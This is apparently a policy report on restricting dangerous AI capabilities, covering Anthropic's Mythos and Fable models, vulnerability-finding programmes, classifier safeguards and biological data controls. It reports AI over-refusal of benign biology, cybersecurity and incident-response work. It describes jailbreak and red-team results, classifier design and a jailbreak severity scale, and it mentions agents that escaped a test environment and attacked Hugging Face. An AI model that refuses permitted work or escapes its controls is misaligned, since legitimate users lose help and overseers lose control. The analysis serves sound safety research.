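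Astra did less well in another test, in which the security company Irregular set it tasks on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" class. So Astra is much better than Sol, but it still can't do some of the work that experts can.

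### Did the restrictions keep attackers out?

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's report that a handful of outsiders in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had been using it ever since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. This is apparently the same incident as the contractors' two weeks of access in April.

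The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but the incident exposed a weakness in the scheme. Anthropic had vetted its partners carefully, and the outsiders got in through a supplier. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model. That goes beyond the evidence, but a state would certainly have more ways in than a chat group.

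Some of Anthropic's current rules would make a repeat harder. Customers must replace access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. The caps on users in the upper tiers also limit how many people an attacker could trick or bribe. But these rules apply to customers, and the known leak came through Anthropic's own supply chain.

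Competitors can end a head start too. The Decoder reported that within about a month of the Glasswing launch, the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that it slightly outscored Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking tasks. OpenAI had its own safeguards, so this did not give attackers the capability, but Anthropic no longer controlled when it would spread.

The more important date is when an open-weight model reaches the same level, because users can then remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A lag of four to seven months from April 2026 would have ended the head start between August and November. But the institute cautioned that its finding did not predict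 whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. The institute and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American models.

The restriction probably delayed most attackers by months rather than years. In the summer of 2026, criminals who wanted a ready-made tool at this level had no easy way to get one. The restriction offered much less assurance against a well-resourced state.

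### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Defenders gain from a head start only when they fix the flaws they find and users install the fixes. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. The security company VulnCheck examined the ledger in November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to project maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

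The backlog was also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

These counts make the programme look worse than it was. Most of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's total were unconfirmed suspicions raised by a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 valid. Repairs were also slow to appear in the ledger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic counted 629 confirmed patches out of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. That is about 12%, three times the earlier share.

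The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) objected. In April, Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox, more than the whole ledger showed as fixed in November. The partners' results may therefore be much better than the public record shows, but outsiders can't check most of them.

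Open-source software is short of people to check and repair vulnerabilities. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it could not check its findings by hand fast enough. Its new free scanner sends reports to projects that sign up, which moves much of the checking to them. According to VulnCheck, of 34 published reports to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity, while nine were still pending. Disproving mistaken reports takes time that volunteers could have spent on repairs.

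An unrepaired flaw becomes more dangerous as other people get similar models. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck took as a sign that others were finding the same flaws. Attackers could find them too. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw and 45 days to fix any other before it publishes the details, down from 90 (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) gives the likelihood of rediscovery as the reason. With the shorter deadlines, users will learn of flaws sooner, but maintainers who are already behind will be under more pressure.

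So far attackers have made little use of these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that the process worked, since attackers have less use for a flaw that the maintainers repair before anyone announces it.

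### Who has to wait?

Every launch partner Anthropic named was based in the United States, and most were among the world's largest technology companies. JPMorganChase was the only major bank on the list. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup reportedly got access soon afterwards at the urging of US officials, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*. Smaller and foreign banks had no such help. More broadly, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies help decide which security firms can offer the best protection. A firm left out of a programme may lose clients to one that got in, even if the excluded firm has better staff.

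The current rules still favour established organisations. Independent researchers can get Defense Access but may not use it to develop exploits, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed an organisation's legal environment as a possible reason for refusal, along with the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. An honest company could therefore be refused because of conditions in its country that it can't change.

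Anthropic's main reply is that early access should go where a successful attack would hurt the most people. The argument is strong for software that everyone shares. When the Linux Foundation's projects or a browser maker fix a flaw, a clinic in Kenya gets the same protection as an American bank, provided it installs the update. The argument is weaker for flaws in one organisation's own systems. A bank that uses Mythos to secure its internal network protects its own customers, but criminals may then attack a bank that lacks the tool.

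The companies can also point out that the wait has been fairly short. Individuals could apply for a Mythos model in October, six months after the first partners got one. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits to its own programme. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* argues that open-source maintainers and small research teams need this help more than big banks do. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits.

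Credits pay for more use of a model, which can both find flaws and write patches. But a person still has to decide whether a report is right and whether a patch will break something else. The $4 million in donations is the only part of Anthropic's announced support for open-source security that can pay for that person's time.

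## Can a public model refuse attackers and still serve everyone else?

The public models share most of their skills with the restricted ones, so their safeguards have to stop attackers from using the dangerous skills. Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented example. Anthropic has explained what the model's classifiers should block and how often they interrupt users, and several outside groups have tested the classifiers.

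### How the classifiers decide

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, describes a two-stage cybersecurity check. A small detector called a probe reads the numbers inside the model as it works and flags conversations that seem related to cybersecurity. A separate, larger language model then examines only the flagged conversations, which saves computing power. The results from both stages together determine whether the answer is blocked.

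To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, added versions that imitate likely jailbreaks, and kept adding new attacks from its automated testers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because these would let an attacker do large-scale damage.

When a request to Fable is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers instead and the user sees a notice. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they turn the fallback on.

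Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
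| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but still block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Allow; a block is probably a false alarm |

Some prohibited activities also have honest uses. For example, defenders regularly test whether an intruder could hide from their monitoring. Anthropic blocks such requests anyway because it thinks answering them would help attackers much more than defenders.

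For Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed its rules so that any user may have the model search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form that computers run. This is a reasonable substitute for asking about motives because defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't. However, it also stops honest researchers from using the model to find flaws in products whose source code is secret.

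The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, because a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin was much larger than for any earlier model. The margin reduces the damage from weak jailbreaks, since a user who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only material that Anthropic would have preferred to allow.

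### Why rare attacks make false alarms so common

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and the rest are harmless. A narrow filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. For a broad filter, the rates are 99% and 5%.

| | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 1 |
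| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | About 1 in 106 | About 1 in 506 |

The broad filter stops four more harmful requests but blocks 39,996 more harmless ones, or 9,999 for each additional harmful one. If each false alarm wastes $1 worth of a user's time, stopping each additional harmful request takes about $10,000 worth of users' time. That loss is worth accepting if the request would have led to an attack on a hospital, but not if the answer wouldn't have helped the attacker.

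Those four requests matter more when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the narrow filter, 20 attempts would give an attacker a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). Against the broad filter, with a 1% chance per attempt, it would be 18%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why companies also watch for repeated blocks and close accounts.

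A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it cleared 90% of the harmless requests the broad filter had flagged, and missed none of the harmful ones, the number wrongly blocked would fall from 49,995 to about 5,000. The service would then block fewer harmless requests and catch more harmful ones than it would with the narrow filter. Anthropic's two-stage design is attractive for this reason, though a real second check would also let some harmful requests through.

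Companies can also look for misuse after the model has answered, when a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. The assessment covers what kind of harm might be involved and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they would not reveal harm that both missed. A 1% rate would also produce about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, so reviewers need the urgency score to decide what to check first.

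### Who runs into the filters

More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, according to early data Anthropic published at launch. This is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biological or computer viruses.

Specialists had a very different experience. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gathers results from independent evaluators:

- Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions.
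- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of them.
- Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% on a graduate-level science test when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and at 56% when blocked questions counted as failures.

Security researchers complained that even simple code analysis set off the filters, the French trade site Developpez reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

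The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended Anthropic's choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Fable would not have been released to the public without the safeguards, so the alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. This is convincing for a programmer who gained a better model on most tasks, but less so for a virologist who kept getting answers from Opus while everyone else got the better model.

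Anthropic has since reduced the false alarms. At launch, it deliberately blocked almost all biology because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, used the new rules to produce training examples and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. For cybersecurity, Axios reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before (Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

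These are Anthropic's own figures, but they suggest that many of the early blocks came from a hurried classifier rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and usefulness. Some conflict is unavoidable, however. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with such work may look the same whether it comes from a drug developer or a poisoner. In August, Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that it was not yet usable for professional biology research.

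Anthropic could have had fewer false alarms by hiding some safeguards from users, as it briefly did in June before apologising. It explained in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that visible safeguards take time to make robust enough to withstand people probing them for weaknesses. Hidden safeguards can be narrower and interrupt fewer people, but Anthropic called its choice to hide them "the wrong tradeoff".

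### Locked out during an attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the July break-in, apparently by the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's test environment. The attackers got in through a malicious dataset, collected login credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's responders wanted AI to help them work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

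Hugging Face's team began with frontier models from commercial providers, which it did not name. To analyse the attack, the team had to submit the intruder's commands and exploit code, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

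Anthropic classifies log analysis, malware analysis and incident response as benign, so such a block would be a false alarm under its rules. The mistake is understandable because the record of an attack contains the same commands as the attack itself. The responders also had to use a model that the AI Security Institute placed some months behind the leading closed models.

Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. That is good advice for a company full of AI engineers, but a hospital or a small water utility may not have the staff or computers to follow it. Anthropic's tier for vetted defenders now covers this kind of work and would suit such organisations better. But even a decision within the two-day target could come too late for an attack that spreads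 over a weekend, so defenders need to apply before anything goes wrong.

### What a request doesn't reveal about its sender

Anthropic explains its high-risk category by saying that a legitimate break-in test differs from a crime in who does the work and who authorised it. A classifier can't confirm either from the text. A user can claim to have permission, and some models accept such claims too easily. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1, the restricted version of Fable 5.1, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. A public model therefore needs safeguards that don't depend on what users say about themselves.

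Account details help only a little in identifying attackers. When the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had to suspend the model for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Even confirming someone's identity does not show what they intend, and a thief may be using an honest customer's account.

Attackers are easier to identify from a pattern of requests over several days than from any single request. Anthropic therefore keeps records of Fable 5 use for 30 days, as it does for Mythos, and also uses them to identify false alarms. It says it does not train models on them. Still, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, did not want Anthropic to keep records of its secret questions. It declined to run its verified evaluation, so the public lacks that independent measurement of the model.

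### How well the safeguards have held

By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and found all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks (MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025)). The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. In the spring of 2026 the institute developed one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours, The Decoder reported. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

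Fable 5 appears to be harder to break. Before launch, Anthropic offered rewards for jailbreaks, and more than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal one. The institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak despite having only a brief testing period, so its partial success is at least as informative as the bounty hunters' failure.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), conducted outside Anthropic's own programme, turned 7,826 harmful requests into hundreds of thousands of automated attacks and used a panel of AI models to check every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attacks, and simple disguises almost never worked. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's earlier replies, and the overall averages understated the remaining weakness. An expanded version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of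 Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and counted a success only when at least four of five judges agreed. But the judges were still AI models, which can mistake a confident but useless answer for real help.

0DIN, a programme that collects jailbreaks from outside researchers, counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The downward trend is encouraging, though the Fable 5 count is too low for a fair comparison because the suspension cut its testing short.

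Anthropic hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1 and published their results. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got an exploit after a second, less capable model supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable. Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

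These tests suggest that breaking the best safeguards now takes far more skill and patience than most criminals would need to find an easier tool. They are weaker evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against a state, which could assign a team to the problem for months and would not report what it found.

### Rating a jailbreak

Within days of Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that users had bypassed the restriction. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. The two sides were using different definitions, and there was no agreed scale for judging how serious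 the finding was.

Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in early July and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The need for one had become more urgent because Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards before the model was suspended. CJS scores each technique on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
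|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

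The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however public or easy the technique is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the two extremes. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while one that yields a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

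Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it scores zero. The same jailbreak would have scored higher in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. The scale therefore measures how much a jailbreak adds to the danger, and its ratings will fall as strong tools spread, even if attacks become more common.

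The scale leaves much to raters' judgement, including which tools count as available. For example, the draft doesn't specify whether attackers count as already having an ability if another company's model can find a flaw but has safeguards against doing so. Raters also have to estimate how much an answer would help an expert and how hard a technique is to discover. A secret held by a trusted reporter gets the lowest score for discoverability, even though someone else may find it independently a week later.

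The total sets a minimum level, which raters can raise but not lower. They can raise it if, for example, a narrow technique reveals a critical new flaw in common software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness. The minimum guards against a company playing down its own problems, but the draft does not name an independent body to do the rating.

A severity level also doesn't determine the response. Anthropic has promised to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. For less severe cases, the draft sets no point at which a company should withdraw a model or a government should step in. The draft also covers only cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that produced advice on growing a pathogen would have no rating.

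## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a model, or unlocked for some users only?

Filters on requests leave dangerous knowledge in the model, so a good enough jailbreak can still reach it. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out of the model, or confine it to a part that only approved users can switch on. Biology is the main test case because a single misuse could start a pandemic.

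General language models learn biology from papers and websites, whereas specialised biological models learn directly from biological data. Evo 2, for example, was trained on genomes and ESM3 on proteins, and both can predict or design new sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such models cannot detect a user's intent or refuse a request. Most of the protection therefore has to come from controls on data and access.

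### Why some data are sensitive

Scientists usually have to measure how well a virus spreads and how ill it makes people, because cells and bodies are so complicated that the virus's genetic sequence does not directly show these traits. The results, called functional data, link particular genetic changes to traits such as transmissibility or the ability to evade immunity. A model trained on enough of these data might predict which changes would make a pathogen more dangerous. Vaccine designers want some of the same predictions to prepare for new variants.

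Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, cite early evidence that leaving data out of training limits what a model can do. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left out many viral sequences, and the models did worse on tests involving viruses. But this evidence concerns sequences, while the strictest controls Bloomfield and colleagues propose are for functional data. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough, the strictest controls would apply to the wrong data.

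### Five levels of access

In 2025 more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues then proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Science, 2026) urged governments and research funders to restrict a similarly narrow set of pathogen data.

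| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with usage records and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Verified identity and hardware login keys |
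| BDL-3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY already works this way for health records in England. An environment for AI would also have to stop anyone from taking out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Existing environments have not handled training runs as large as this would require.

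The controls would cover only new data, so developers could still train on everything already published. This limits both the burden and the benefit of the controls. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as publicly funded laboratories.

Two other proposals apply tiers to the models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would base access on the tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions a model refuses, recommends removing the worst material from training data and opening other dual-use content to verified scientists. It noted in July that nobody had systematically used checks on scientists' institutions to grant such access. By November, Anthropic had expanded its programme for vetting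 biomedical organisations, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Which scientists would have to wait?

Public health researchers also need the data at the upper levels. Vaccine developers study how viruses evade immunity, and disease trackers look for animal viruses that might infect people. Makers of diagnostic tests need to know which variants their tests would miss.

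Experience with human genetic data suggests that approval could be slow. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and independent appeals. They also want Congress to pay for a shared secure environment, because small laboratories could not afford one with enough computing power for AI.

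*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises perhaps the hardest case, the start of an outbreak. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But scientists most need to share data in the first days, when there may be only a few cases and no official declaration. An automatic exemption for new human infections would be safer than one that depends on a board's decision.

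Data controls must also account for government plans to pool data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on massive scientific datasets. EBRC (2026), a research consortium for engineering biology, warned that combining low-risk records could reveal features of a pathogen that no single collection reveals. A board that classifies each dataset separately would miss this risk. NTI considers it an open question whether controls can cover only data on human pathogens or must extend to other biological data.

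### Three ways to limit what a model knows

**Filtering** removes dangerous material from the data before training, so the model never learns it. But if different groups of users should have access to different knowledge, the developer has to train a separate model for each group.

**Unlearning** means training a finished model further so that it does badly on a chosen subject. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch, but it often hides the knowledge without erasing it.

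With **separable parts**, the developer trains the model to keep its knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate part of the network, then switches that part on or off for different users. One training run can produce many versions of the model, but this requires changing the training method.

Later training can restore some of the knowledge that these methods remove, and it does so most easily after unlearning.

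### What filtering experiments found

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their filter first looked for suspicious keywords. In one version, it dropped every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and cleared nearly half. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

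In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of biological models.

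| Experiment | Model size, in weights | Effect on the removed subject | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | No better than chance on one test of threat-related knowledge, and a smaller drop on a multiple-choice test | No loss observed on unrelated subjects |
| Rathi and Radford | Up to 1.8 billion | The largest model did about as well as an ordinary one trained with a 7,000th of the computing power | Less harm than from removing whole documents |
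| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Larger models gained only 36% of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins | 99% of the usual improvement for other proteins |

Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models in both experiments that compared model sizes. Maiwald and colleagues explain that filtered models improve more slowly on the sensitive subject as they grow than unfiltered models do. This is encouraging for frontier models, which are much larger than any of the models tested.

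However, the average loss in the protein experiment came mostly from one virus family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance had the most room to fall there. A developer would therefore need to test a filter on each pathogen of concern. The language-model results also come from harmless substitute questions, which measure factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

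A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models did well. They note that someone who can find such a document could also read it without the model, so the added danger may be limited. A company could also unlock knowledge this way, by connecting the model to a sensitive database only for trusted users. This would be much simpler than building separable parts, though it might suit looking up facts better than work that requires deep expertise.

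One unlearning method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. On ordinary questions, it was about as effective as filtering, and it also stopped the model from using answers supplied in the prompt. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall. Training filtered models on deliberately false biology texts failed, and often left them with more of the unwanted knowledge.

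### One model with parts that switch off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published a method in July for building separable parts. They call it gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). It adds small modules to each layer of the network, one for each dual-use field, and controls which weights change during training:

1. The developer labels the training data as general or as belonging to one of the fields.
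2. When the model trains on virology text, the main network and the virology module work together. The training algorithm always adjusts the module but adjusts the main network only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module.
3. When the model trains on general text, the algorithm adjusts the main network. It sometimes switches on a random module too, so that the network learns to work with or without it.
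4. After training, the developer chooses which modules to switch on for each user.

The main test used a model with 800 million parameters. It trained on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus 160 million tokens divided among virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. Each of the four modules can be included or left out, so one training run can produce 16 combinations.

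The researchers compared five versions of the model, one with only general knowledge and four that each added one field. They also tested branching, in which a developer trains a general model, then adds a field to a copy of it. Another form of branching uses fewer resources by keeping one model and training a small add-on, called an adapter, for each field.

| Method | Computing power to train five versions | What the company has to run | Removal of unwanted fields |
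|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Five times that of one ordinary model | Five models | Strong |
| Branching with full copies | Same as one ordinary model | Five models | Close to filtering |
| Branching with adapters | Same as one ordinary model | One model with add-ons | Close to filtering |
| Unlearning | Same as one ordinary model | Five models | Mostly superficial |
| GRAM | Same as one ordinary model | One model with modules | Close to filtering |

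GRAM was therefore no better than adapters in the basic test. But when the researchers switched on several fields at once, GRAM kept its performance, while the adapters interfered with each other. GRAM would be the better choice for a hospital that needs both virology and cybersecurity.

GRAM also did better when half the training data had no labels. To measure this, the researchers used a compute ratio:

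compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match the tested model ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the tested model is as good as the ordinary one, and 0 would mean it had learned nothing about the field. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on the fields it was supposed to lack, while filtering and adapters each scored 0.85. This is probably because once a module specialises in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too. Tolerance of missing labels could be GRAM's most useful property, because nobody can perfectly label all of a frontier model's training data.

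The 0.60 figure means that with the relevant module switched off, the model still predicted text in that field as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. Some of that ability reflects general language skill, which helps with any text, but a developer should not assume that switching off a module removes all knowledge of the field.

### Would it work in a frontier model?

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Both filtering and GRAM left larger models further behind an ordinary model on the removed fields, with little effect on general ability. The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because the researchers trained each model of 2 billion weights or more only once. At 5 billion weights, GRAM also did better than expected on the field it was meant to keep, which they attribute to its settings.

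Nobody knows whether the pattern continues at frontier scale. The researchers did not test how GRAM interacts with post-training, which could strengthen or undo the separation. They measured how well models predicted text, which does not directly show whether a model could help with a laboratory task. Building GRAM into a commercial system would also take a lot of engineering.

A harder problem is the overlap between useful and dangerous abilities. A virology module would also hold facts that vaccine designers need. Cybersecurity looks even less suited to this approach, because hacking depends so much on general programming ability that switching off a module trained on security papers would probably leave much of the model's hacking skill intact.

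Anthropic provided computing power for the scaling experiments, but Fable and Mythos still differ only in their safeguards. If Fable lacked a virology module, a jailbreak would give an attacker much less. Approved scientists could still use the full model if the company could identify them.

### How large is the danger?

The value of all these measures depends on how much a model would help an attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models'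 safety classifiers were off.

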